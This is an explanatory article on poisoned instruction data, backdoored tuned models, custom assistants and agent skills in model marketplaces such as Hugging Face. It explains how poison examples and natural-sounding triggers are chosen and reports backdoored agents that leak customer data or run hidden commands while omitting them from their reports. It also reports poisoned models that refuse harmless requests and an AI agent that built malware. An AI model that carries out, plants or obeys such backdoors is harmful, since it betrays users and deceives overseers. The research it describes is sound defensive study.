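# Malicious instruction data and configurations in language model marketplaces

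## Shared datasets, tuned models and custom assistants

A language model marketplace is a website where people publish material for adapting a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which responds to text with text) for others, mostly strangers, to use. The material includes training data, models that somebody has already trained further, assistants that consist of little more than a page of written instructions, and folders that teach an AI agent (a model that can operate software on its own) how to do a particular job. Sharing makes sense because hardly anyone can afford to train a large model from scratch.

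Using a shared dataset, tuned model or custom assistant lets a stranger influence how the system behaves. Malicious instruction data and configurations are shared items whose creators have built in a behaviour that the user neither wants nor knows about. The behaviour can enter through training on examples that somebody has tampered with, or without any training, through text included in the model's input each time it runs.

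### Instruction tuning and poisoned examples

Language models get their general ability from an initial round of training on a very large amount of ordinary text, which teaches them to continue any passage. A model at that stage may well respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on pairs of an instruction and the response it should give. For example, the instruction might be "Summarise this review in one sentence: The kettle boils quickly, but the lid came loose within a week", and the response "A fast kettle with a badly fitted lid."

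For each pair, the training software works out how probable the model finds the written response, one word or piece of a word at a time. It then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) so that the response becomes slightly more probable. For an instruction *x* and a response made of the pieces *y₁*, *y₂* and so on, training lowers the quantity

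L = −[log p(*y₁* | *x*) + log p(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) + log p(*y₃* | *x*, *y₁*, *y₂*) + …]

The base model is the model before this training, and the tuned model is the result. The formula does not measure whether a response is true or safe, so the software trains the model towards a malicious response just as it does towards the summary of the kettle review.

A poisoned example is a training example that someone places in a dataset to give the tuned model a behaviour its owner does not want. Suppose a kettle maker adds reviews that name its brand to a public dataset and pairs each one with a glowing summary, whatever the reviewer complained about. A model tuned on that dataset may learn to summarise other reviews of the brand the same way. A planted behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by the attacker is called a backdoor. The brand name is the trigger that activates it in this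 example. Triggers can be words, phrases or sentence structures. An attacker can also tie the behaviour to a whole task or topic, without any special wording.

*Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two goals of an attacker who plants a backdoor. The model should do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present, and it should work properly the rest of the time. Meeting the second goal makes the backdoor hard to notice, because a buyer who tests the tuned model on a few dozen kettle reviews that don't contain the trigger will find nothing wrong with it.

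To compare attacks, researchers count. The poison budget is the number or share of training examples that are poisoned, so 50 bad pairs in a dataset of 10,000 make a budget of 50, or 0.5%. Say a tester then gives the tuned model 200 reviews that name the brand and gets undeserved praise for 180 of them. The attack success rate, the share of inputs meeting the attacker's condition on which the model does what the attacker wants, is 90%. If the model also gushes over 8 out of 1,000 reviews that do not name the brand, the spillover rate is 0.8%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

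The last two numbers should be read together. A model that praised every kettle would have a perfect attack success rate, but people would soon notice something was wrong. The attack success rate should also be compared with chance. A model that sorts texts into two classes at random will pick the attacker's preferred class half the time, so Zhang and colleagues set their baseline at 50% for two classes and about 17% for six. An attack success rate of 60% would be only slightly above the baseline with two classes, but far above it with six.

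### What people share, and where

Hugging Face, an American company, runs the largest marketplace for data and models. Its site, the Hub, works much like the sites where programmers share code. The *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models, over 1 million datasets and 2 million small applications as of early December 2026. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the September announcement that NVIDIA had agreed to buy the company for about $12.9 billion, gives a similar number of models and more than 18 million users, but only 500,000 datasets. Hugging Face's own dataset count is the better one to use because it is first-hand and more recent. Neither count separates instruction datasets from the images, audio and other data on the Hub.

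The site is also growing too fast for anyone to read everything users upload. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), users added about 2 million repositories (the folders in which the Hub keeps models, datasets and applications) in the first ten months of 2026, which works out to about 6,500 a day.

What an attacker can do depends a good deal on the kind of thing they publish.

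| Shared item | Who writes it | What a user can inspect | What an attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction dataset | Anyone who can collect or write examples | Every example, as plain text | The examples, or some of them |
| Tuned model or adapter | Anyone who can run the training | The files, though weights are only numbers; the training data if the author publishes it | The finished weights, and whatever text or code comes with them |
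| Custom assistant | Anyone who can write instructions | The replies, but not the instructions | The text placed before the user's message |
| Skill | Anyone who can write a procedure | Every file in the folder | Instructions that the agent reads and scripts that it may run |

Datasets are the most open of the four. A visitor to the Hub can read the examples and the author's description in a browser, and the version history shows what changed and when. But checking a large dataset by hand is slow. At ten seconds per pair, a dataset of 50,000 would take about 140 hours, and the reader would have to recognise a poisoned example on sight. Someone who poisons a dataset also has less control than any other attacker here, because the poison has to remain effective after somebody else chooses the base model, decides how long to train it and perhaps mixes in other data.

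Publishing a tuned model removes those uncertainties. The attacker runs the whole training, can use as many poisoned examples as they like, and can check that the backdoor works before uploading anything. The person who downloads the model gets the weights but not necessarily the training data, and nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading several billion numbers. People often share an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a user loads on top of an unchanged base model. Of the 134,553 models that Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* attributes to Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fully tuned models. 凤凰网 reports that the total has since passed 170,000.

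Most of these models have almost no users. Hugging Face's summer report found that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of model repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. An attacker who uploads a backdoored model under an unknown name can therefore expect to reach almost nobody. To reach more people, several of the attackers described below imitated names that people already trusted.

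A tuned model usually comes with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. It adds, for instance, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The software runs the template before every reply. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that a template can also add text that never appears in the chat window. An attacker can thus change what a good model does without altering its weights.

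A custom assistant is a general model adapted by written instructions alone and shared with others. The best-known are OpenAI's custom GPTs. Users had made over 3 million of them by the time Zhang and colleagues described the building process in 2024. A builder typed what the assistant should do in ordinary language and could add reference documents and connections to outside services. One of their examples finds upcoming concerts at a venue and makes a playlist of the artists. The builder could then offer the assistant to others in OpenAI's GPT Store.

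OpenAI hid the builder's instructions from other users to protect the builder's work, and hid users' conversations from the builder. It also reviewed assistants for fraudulent, hateful or explicit content. Hiding the instructions is fair to honest builders, but it means users can judge an assistant only by its replies. An attacker cannot alter the underlying model, which belongs to OpenAI or another established company. Zhang and colleagues worry most about a business that builds someone else's assistant into its own application, where the assistant's answers feed into further steps, perhaps without anyone reading each one.

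Skills are the newest of these goods. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical skill as a folder with a text file that names the skill and sets out a procedure, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. The agent loads and follows the text, and may run the scripts, with whatever access to files and accounts its owner has given it. One hub, SkillsMP, indexes over 4 million skill files. Yang and colleagues collected 85,130 skills from another hub, ClawHub.

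An attacker who writes a skill can use the code in its scripts or the instructions in its text, and the instructions can do harm on their own. Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill for summarising spreadsheets whose last step tells the agent to send the file to an outside address, supposedly for validation. Because an agent can act on a hidden instruction, the harm can go beyond the wrong answers that a custom assistant might give. Attackers put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026.

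### Ordinary malware in model repositories

Security firms reported multiple malicious repositories on Hugging Face in 2026, and in several of them the attack did not depend on the language model. A repository can hold program files next to the weights, and some software for loading models will run those programs if the user permits it. The weights can also be a risk if the author saved them in pickle, a common Python file format that can carry code as well as numbers. The Next Web (2026) described pickled models that open a connection to the attacker and give them control of the computer that loads the model. This is conventional malware that attacks the computer and would work the same way in a spreadsheet or a game.

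In October, the firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face that posed as small test versions of Qwen2, Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. They were published through seven accounts. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no language model, but it held a script that used the victim's server to mine cryptocurrency. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not catch it. The site removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. The campaign may have been smaller than the download figures suggest, because a download does not necessarily mean an infection, and Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet took in only about $5,000.

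On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a tuned version of Llama, Meta's open model, but the files were a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the investigation by the security firm JFrog, which concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the fake. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and sent the agent's credentials to Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of an outside victim.

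An earlier fake probably reached more people. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (HiddenLayer, May 2026) describes a copy of an OpenAI release, altered to download password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The copy's page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

Defences against malicious programs shipped with a model do little against a backdoor in its weights, and vice versa. A careful user who refuses to run any such program would have been safe from the fake Qwen2 repositories, but would still be exposed to a backdoor, because the weights are the part the user wants to run. A malware scanner would also find nothing in a poisoned example, which is just a sentence or two of text. Attackers can combine the two approaches, as in the Mir2k models, where an altered chat template made the model ask users to run a program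 hidden in its own file.

Düzgün found the Mir2k models on 26 November by scanning all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. That is a tiny share of the repositories, but it is best read as a minimum for a narrow class of attack. All five models used the same file format and carried altered templates, some with a hidden program. A search for altered templates or hidden programs would not detect a backdoor trained into a model's weights.

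### Poisoned datasets in circulation

None of these incidents is a confirmed case of a poisoned instruction dataset reaching the public. They involved programs, altered templates or malicious skills, and none depended on what a model had learned from training examples. Such datasets may still exist, since Düzgün's scan covered models and did not cover the Hub's million datasets.

Some reports of attacks mention datasets in a way that can mislead. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes criminals who used private Hugging Face datasets to store stolen data that nobody was meant to train on.

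In July, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials. More worryingly, somebody with enough access could in principle alter a popular dataset without its author's knowledge. The company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). This is reassuring about the break-in, but it doesn't address datasets that were already bad when uploaded.

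A poisoned dataset would also be much harder to notice than a cryptocurrency miner. In the fake Qwen2 campaign, Pluto Security watched nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator had intervened. A tuned model that slightly favors one brand of kettle would not attract attention in this way, and an owner who suspected a problem would still have to find which of several thousand examples caused it.

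## Trigger phrases planted by training examples

In honest kettle reviews, a brand name appears with both praise and complaints, so it does little to predict the response. If the kettle maker adds 50 poisoned examples that name the brand, all with glowing responses, the name becomes a good predictor of praise. Training then strengthens the link between the two, even if no example states the rule. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the result as a conditional instruction that the model has learned.

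Some examples strengthen the link much more than others, so an attacker who can slip only a hundred into a dataset will want to choose them carefully.

### Which examples teach the most

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), Wan, Wallace and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a way to choose poisoned training examples. They used "James Bond" to stand in for any phrase an attacker might target, such as a politician's name. They wanted a model to judge any text containing the phrase favourably, so that it would classify a hostile review as positive and an abusive comment as harmless. The models they used are small and old by 2026 standards, but their reasoning still explains why a poisoned example works.

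They started from a much simpler program than a language model. It counts how often each word or short phrase occurs in a text, multiplies every count by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the text is positive:

p(positive | *x*) = σ(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + …)

Here *x₁* is the count of the first phrase in the program's vocabulary and *w₁* is its weight. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. "Delightful" would have a positive weight and "tedious" a negative one. "James Bond" should start near zero, since people mention him in both good and bad reviews.

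The attacker wants to raise the trigger's weight, *w_T*. Suppose the program trains on a text with the label "positive". The loss (the quantity that training lowers) is L = −log p, and its slope with respect to the trigger's weight is

∂L/∂*w_T* = −*x_T* / (1 + e^(*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + …)) = −*x_T*(1 − p)

where *x_T* is the number of times the trigger occurs in the text. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. A negative slope therefore means that the trigger's weight goes up, and a steeper slope means that it goes up further.

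The slope is steep when the text repeats the trigger and the program rates the text as negative. A text that the program already rates as 99% likely to be positive barely moves the trigger's weight, because the error is only 1%. A text rated at 20% has an error of 80%, so it moves the weight 80 times as far. Training also changes the weights of the other words in the text, but those words vary from one poisoned example to the next, whereas the trigger is in all of them.

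A language model is not a word counter, of course, and calculating exact slopes through models with billions of weights would have cost too much. Wan and colleagues instead turned the two conditions into a score. They took existing datasets, replaced the names of people with the trigger phrase, and gave each resulting text *x* the value

φ(*x*) = Norm(count(*x*)) − Norm(p(positive | *x*))

The count is the number of times the trigger appears. The probability comes from a language model that the attacker has tuned, because the attacker cannot inspect the victim's model. Norm rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the texts becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The attacker then keeps the texts with the highest scores.

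The paper illustrates the score with four sentences, all correctly labelled as positive. Normalising over just those four gives the following:

| Sentence, in outline | Count | p(positive) | Norm(count) | Norm(p) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The characters are bland, but Bond saves the film | 1 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| A puzzled remark that repeats the name three times | 3 | 0.22 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
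| A classic tale of loyalty and love | 1 | 0.92 | 0 | 1 | −1.00 |
| The new film uses all the classic Bond elements | 2 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.06 |

The puzzled remark ranks first by a wide margin. The tale of loyalty and love ranks last, although most people would pick it to teach a model to like James Bond.

The scores printed in the paper are different and put the fourth sentence first. Normalising over a whole corpus would change the numbers, but the second sentence would still come first under any range because it has both the highest count and the lowest probability. The printed scores are probably a mistake. With the same probabilities, φ ranks the four sentences in the same order as the slope it stands in for, *x_T*(1 − p), which gives 0.38, 2.34, 0.08 and 0.94.

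### Correct labels and wrong ones

An attacker who can use wrong labels can easily find texts with a high score. The attacker takes a scathing review that mentions James Bond several times and labels it positive. The model's prediction is far from that label, so training on the example quickly strengthens the trigger's link to praise. But anyone who reads the example will see that the label is wrong.

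A clean-label example avoids this because its response is correct. The attacker therefore has to search among texts that really are positive for ones that a model mistakes for negative. Wan and colleagues found that this search also turned up many mislabeled texts, which they removed by hand. Most of the remaining texts were only faintly positive. One was little more than a greeting, "Hey James Bond!", and a human checker would have no strong reason to object to labeling it positive. Clean-label examples would survive even if the owner relabeled all the data, because the new labels would be the same.

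Clean-label examples make the attack weaker. The success rate was 55.6% with 100 of them, compared with 92.8% with 100 wrongly labelled examples. Choosing texts because they surprise a model also helps defenders, since a filter can search for surprising examples too.

### Why the behaviour spreads to other tasks

Those percentages come from tasks without poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues tuned versions of Google's T5 model on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Five were for judging whether a text was favourable, and five were for judging whether it was abusive or offensive. The team added poisoned examples to three of the first kind and two of the second.

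They then tested the tuned models on thirteen tasks that were not in the training data. Four were about opinions of products, food and the like, and nine were about abuse, including threats, obscenity and hate speech. For each task, they took texts whose correct answer was negative, inserted the trigger, and counted how often the model gave the positive answer instead.

With enough wrongly labelled examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights got nearly all of these texts wrong. They classified a death threat as not a threat if it mentioned James Bond. Their accuracy on ordinary texts did not drop. The method also worked with other phrases, including one that was itself an insult. When the team reversed the attack to make "James Bond" a negative signal, it succeeded 81% of the time.

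The spread makes sense given what the poisoned examples had in common. The right answer was "positive" in one dataset and something like "not toxic" in another, so linking the trigger to a single answer word would fit only some of the examples. Linking it to a broader idea, roughly that the text contains nothing bad, fits all of them and also applies to a threat detector that the attacker has never seen. One set of weights handles every task, and instruction tuning is meant to make skills carry over from practised tasks to new ones, so a backdoor can carry over in the same way.

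If this explanation is right, variety in the poisoned tasks should matter, and a second experiment supports this. In that experiment, the attacker tried to ruin the model's output on any task, such as translation, summarisation or question answering. Wan and colleagues tuned models on 756 tasks and tested them on 119 others. In the more effective version of the attack, the poisoned responses just repeated the trigger phrase.

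The team kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many tasks they spread them over. With only two poisoned tasks, inserting the trigger lowered scores on the new tasks by 10.6 points. This was barely more than the 8.1 points an unpoisoned model lost, since swapping names in a text can make the reference answer wrong. With 36 tasks, the loss was between 42.9 and 46.0 points in every run. With 18, it ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points, so the attacker would have needed some luck.

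The choice of examples also matters for some tasks. Wrongly labelled examples picked by score did worse than those picked at random on new opinion tasks (69.2% against 83.8%) but much better on new abuse tasks (70.7% against 37.7%). The score is therefore mainly useful for affecting unfamiliar tasks.

A backdoor does not always generalise as the attacker intended. In the second experiment, the examples taught the model to repeat the trigger phrase, but on new tasks it mostly produced fragments, averaging two characters. This is good enough for an attacker who only wants to cause failures. An attacker who wants a particular output would have to test for it, and somebody who contributes examples to another person's dataset usually can't.

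### Instructions as triggers

Unlike the trigger "James Bond", which appears in the text that the model judges, the trigger in *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) is the instruction itself. Crowdsourced datasets often pair large numbers of texts with a few instructions written by volunteers, such as "Is this film review positive?" An attacker posing as a volunteer rewords the instruction on a small share of the examples, as little as 1%, choosing only examples with the same correct answer. The reviews and their labels are unchanged, so these are clean-label examples. After training, the model gives that answer whenever it receives the reworded instruction, whatever the review says.

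The team tested this attack on four datasets, covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and question types. They tuned models from the FLAN-T5 family, which Google had built from T5. With a replacement instruction written by ChatGPT, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time on average, and its lowest rate was 88.5%, on the tweets. The best of five older clean-label methods, which alter the texts rather than the instruction, averaged 46.0%. Inserting a rare word into the film reviews succeeded only 5.1% of the time, about what ordinary mistakes would produce in a clean model with a 4.4% error rate.

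Xu and colleagues suspect that instructions make strong triggers because instruction tuning trains these models to attend closely to them. The trigger's wording must also differ enough from the usual instruction for the model to distinguish the two. Swapping one word for a synonym gave an average attack success rate of 12.4%, whereas an irrelevant sentence about applying for a PhD gave 80.4%. The irrelevant sentence would look strange to anyone browsing the dataset, but plausible instructions written by ChatGPT were more effective than either.

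The team also attached the malicious instruction written for film reviews to examples from the other three datasets. It made no sense there, but it still beat the best text-altering attack on each dataset. Models trained on a single poisoned dataset also showed the behaviour on 15 datasets they had never seen, with tasks such as working out which noun a pronoun refers to. A model that had learned to answer "Yes" to the reworded film-review question might also answer "Yes" when asked whether one statement follows from another. The behaviour spread in the same way as in the James Bond experiments, but the trigger was stronger and only one task had to be poisoned.

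An instruction trigger is limited in practice because it has no effect until somebody gives the model that instruction, whereas anybody might mention James Bond. A person posting abuse on a forum can write anything in the post but normally can't change the instruction that the forum's moderation system uses. The attack is more worrying where the attacker can query the model directly, or where the operator copies instructions from a public collection the attacker contributed to.

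The main experiments also involved choosing a label from a short list. But in a smaller test, the team trained a version of Llama 2 to respond to the trigger with a fixed toxic sentence. It did so 92.8% of the time for one sentence and 95.8% for another.

### Triggers that make an agent act

A wrong label does limited damage unless somebody relies on it, but an agent's output includes tool calls, which the program around the model, often called a harness, carries out. A tool call is a request in a fixed format to do something, such as look up a customer's order or run a command. The trigger can come from the user or from the web pages, files and database records that the agent reads as it works.

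In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to plant such a backdoor. The most direct is to poison the instruction dataset. ServiceNow, the software company where most of the team worked, suggests in its plain-language account, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, that an attacker could do this by contributing to an open-source dataset that developers trust.

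One set of experiments used a simulated shop assistant trained on 4,000 examples from conversations in which an agent had successfully helped a customer. In the poisoned examples, a harmless-looking notice appeared in a customer's record, and the agent's next action sent the customer's details to an outside server. The agent then continued with the order as normal. With 100 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 2.5%, a tuned Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion weights leaked the data in 97.1% of test tasks. For an agent that browses websites, 454 poisoned examples among about 45,000 gave an attack success rate of 99.1%. Both agents did their jobs about as well as agents tuned on clean data.

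The wording of the trigger made a large difference. At a budget of 5%, a natural-sounding trigger in a web page worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of similar length worked only 8.4% of the time. The team's explanation is that a string without the patterns of ordinary language takes more examples to learn. This makes it harder to catch poison by looking for gibberish, since the triggers that work best on a small budget look like normal text.

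Attackers can also poison training data without contributing examples themselves. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent use websites or tools, record what it does, and train a smaller agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions where the teacher would read them. When the teacher followed them, the recording of its mistake became a training example. In the web experiment, other models graded the recordings and removed poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned examples (2.3% of the total) remained. The smaller agent then followed the same hidden text in 91.7% of web tasks and in all of the shop tasks.

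To measure how often agents obey hidden instructions without poisoned training, the team tried the same text on the smaller agents before tuning. It worked 41% of the time on the web and 17% in the shop, so training accounted for about half of the effect on the web and most of it in the shop. This may be the study's most uncomfortable result for a marketplace, since an honest author could unknowingly publish a poisoned dataset.

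These agents were weak by current standards. The tuned web agent finished only about 16% of its tasks even without interference. The attack also depends on the agent having a tool that can send data out, and on the malicious action fitting in with the task. When the attack tried to make the web agent visit an attacker's site instead of leaking data, it succeeded 69% of the time and the share of tasks completed fell to 5%, which an owner would notice quickly.

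### Coding agents

Coding agents are an obvious target because their job includes running commands on the user's computer. On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a tuned model) can make these agents run an attacker's code. The same month, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a team from Microsoft and Northeastern University, published detailed experiments on this kind of attack in *Kerkoporta*. Three of them also co-wrote the blog post.

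The attacker in *Kerkoporta* controls all of the training and publishes the finished model. Each poisoned example is a recording of a coding session in which the trigger appears in something the agent reads, such as a file, and the agent's next step includes the attacker's command. *Kerkoporta* tests three commands, which delete the user's working files, leak the user's command-line history, or give the attacker remote access. In the last two cases, the agent also completes its assigned task, and its closing message can omit the extra command.

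The team tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion weights, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. To about 2,400 clean recordings, they added either 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones, along with an unpoisoned counterpart of each so that the model would learn to act only when the trigger was present. The poisoned recordings made up about a sixth of the final mix with the smaller amount and a quarter with the larger.

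On new tasks like those in the training data, the attack success rate was between 86% and 100% with either budget. In a harder test that placed the trigger in five real open-source projects, the rate was 33% to 63% with the smaller budget, depending on the model and the command, and 84% to 95% with the larger one. The spillover rate was zero in eleven of the twelve combinations and 5% in the other.

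These budgets are much larger than the 2.5% in the shop experiment. Part of the gap probably comes from the tests, because the shop tasks closely resembled the training data, and the coding backdoor also did well at the lower budget on tasks similar to its training data. The triggers may also contribute, since *Kerkoporta*'s example is a made-up keyword, which would be harder to learn than a natural-sounding notice.

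A person or program monitoring the agent's reasoning could have detected the backdoor. The Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act, and the poisoned recordings contained reasoning that openly acknowledged the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left those lines out, the attack success rate in the five projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and 0% for the larger. They think even larger models might be able to learn the backdoor without such lines, but they did not test any.

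Poisoning also made the models worse at coding, which would put people off downloading them. On a test of command-line tasks, the smaller model's score dropped from 31.0% to 24.1%. To repair the damage, the team used a short round of reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at tasks and reinforces the successful ones. The smaller model's score rose to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and its backdoor still worked 96.2% of the time. The larger model fell from 40.9% to 35.8% and recovered only to 36.5%. The clean models did not get the extra training, so the smaller model's gain doesn't show that poisoning helps, but a buyer comparing scores would see only that the backdoored version scored higher.

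The training recordings came from one harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, where the backdoor worked 97% of the time in the smaller model and 91% in the larger. In Pi, an open-source harness, the figures were 74% and 77%, and in OpenAI's Codex they were 37% and 63%. The attack probably worked least often in Codex because Codex expects commands in a different format. The team also showed that an attacker can restrict a backdoor to one harness, so a clean result in another harness doesn't rule out a backdoor.

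An attacker could also plant a backdoor much earlier, during pretraining on ordinary text. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained Qwen3 models from scratch with poison in 0.1% of that text, then tuned them into command-line agents using only clean data. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, ran the attacker's command about 92% of the time when the trigger was present. Checking every example in the instruction dataset would not have prevented this backdoor. However, 0.1% of a language model's pretraining text is a lot of text to plant, and most people who share models or data on a marketplace are not involved in pretraining.

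Planting a backdoor in an existing model is much cheaper. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University and a security advocate for the company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reported that it took about an hour.

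The accounts of what the model then did differ a little. Antipov's *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (2026) presents the test as a warning to people who trust code written by AI. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), an automated news digest, reports that ten malicious examples were enough to make the model execute remote code. Both could be true, since a flaw in generated code can let an attacker run commands on the computer that uses it. The digest's figure of ten is the least certain of these details. A single demonstration is good evidence that the attack takes little effort, but it can't show how reliably the backdoor works or how often it misfires.

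The result does not appear to be limited to one model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE describes planting the same backdoor in five well-known open-weight coding models, with one small round of tuning for each. The outcome was the same in every model that the researcher validated. The trigger was a concept that the model had to recognise from many small clues. This is harder to train than a fixed phrase, but it leaves no suspicious string to search for.

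## Poisoning tied to a task or topic, without a trigger

An attacker can poison a model without a trigger by tying the unwanted behaviour to a whole task or topic. Suppose an online shop adds 25 reviews of various products to a dataset, each with an accurate summary that ends by recommending the shop. A model tuned on that dataset may learn to add the recommendation whenever it summarises a review. The advert would then reach everyone who asks for a review summary, and searching their requests for suspicious phrases would find nothing because no particular word activates the behaviour.

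### Brand names and needless refusals

In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested an early, unconditional version of this attack, which aimed to make models mention McDonald's whatever the user asked. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, answer instructions from an existing dataset and mention the brand in its responses. Each poisoned example paired the original instruction with GPT-3.5's response, so the dataset didn't contain the request to mention the brand.

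The team poisoned between 1% and 10% of a dataset of 52,000 examples and used it to tune three sizes of OPT, an open model from Meta. They tested the tuned models on about 15,000 human-written instructions from a different dataset. The models named McDonald's more often as the share of poisoned examples rose, and larger models were more susceptible. When the team asked for Sweden's most famous companies, one model listed McDonald's first. Llama 2, a newer model about as big as the largest OPT tested, was more resistant when up to 5% of the examples were poisoned.

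The same method can make a model refuse harmless requests. GPT-3.5 wrote responses explaining why it could not answer each question, and models tuned on them learned to invent their own excuses. One declined to name the largest US state, saying it could not browse the internet. A user could easily mistake this for ordinary caution or a technical limit.

Shu and colleagues found that poisoning hardly changed the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but the test could not have revealed any damage. A clean OPT model averaged 25.39% and one with the brand-name poison averaged 25.36%, both about what guessing would score on questions with four options.

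### A hidden instruction on one subject

A model that brings up hamburgers in every conversation will soon make people suspicious. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, confined the behaviour to one subject. The attacker chooses a set of requests *T*, which can be as loose as "discussing Joe Biden", and an instruction *p*, such as to describe him negatively. The tuned model *M* should then respond to a request *x* as follows:

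M(*x*) = the response to *x* followed by *p*, if *x* belongs to *T*

M(*x*) = the response to *x* alone, otherwise

Yan and colleagues call *p* a virtual prompt because it never appears in the model's input. If a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model responds as though the user had asked for a negative one, but a log of the input would not contain that instruction.

The team had ChatGPT write varied requests about the subject. Another OpenAI model answered them with the attacker's hidden instruction attached, and the team then deleted the instruction to produce the poisoned examples. They replaced 520 of the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset (1%) with these and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on the result. The table gives the share of test responses that showed the planted behaviour. The middle column is for a clean model that received the attacker's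 instruction openly with each request.

| Planted behaviour | Clean model | Clean model, instruction given openly | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| Extra line in Python code | 0.0% | 6.1% | 39.6% |

Poisoning worked better than telling the model what to do. This small model was not very good at following instructions, and the poisoned examples showed it what a slanted response looks like. Abortion was the hardest subject to influence, perhaps because the pretraining data already contained so much about it.

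The rate of 44.5% is limited by requests that leave no room for a slant, such as asking whom Biden served under as vice president. The OpenAI model that wrote the poisoned responses reached only 44.0% on the same test when given the instruction openly, so the tuned model had learned about as much as it could from its examples. Far fewer examples also had a large effect, with 52 making 40% of responses about Biden negative and 26 making 26% negative.

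The poisoned examples had to be about the subject, though. When the team used Shu and colleagues' method, which attaches the instruction to random requests, the same number of examples made only 10.5% of responses about Biden negative.

The poisoned behaviour was mostly limited to the task or topic the attacker chose. The extra line of code, which harmlessly printed a message, appeared in only 3.0% of responses to questions about Java, another programming language. GPT-4 rated the poisoned model's responses about Biden at 5.3 out of 10, down from 7.3 for the clean model, but its ratings for general requests were nearly the same (5.0 against 5.1). A buyer would see the drop only by testing the model on Biden. Even then, Yan and colleagues found the bias hard to recognise without looking up information.

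### Ten poisoned examples among a thousand

These teams each chose their own subjects and models, so their results don't explain why some attacks work better than others. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that varies the design of the poison and mostly keeps the budget fixed. The attacker wants certain words to appear in responses to one task. A response to that task counts as a success if it contains any of those words, and a response to any other task counts as spillover if it contains one.

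The main target task was writing a poem from a title. The team tuned the models on 1,000 clean examples, 50 from each of 20 other tasks, plus 10 poisoned poems. They then tested the models on 500 new titles and on 500 requests from 50 other tasks. They varied the poison in four ways.

| Design choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Kind of content | A year, an animal, a place or a person's name |
| Fixed or category | Always the same word or name, or any member of a category, such as any Central American country |
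| Mentions per poisoned response | One or five |
| Length of response | About 100, 500 or 1,000 words |

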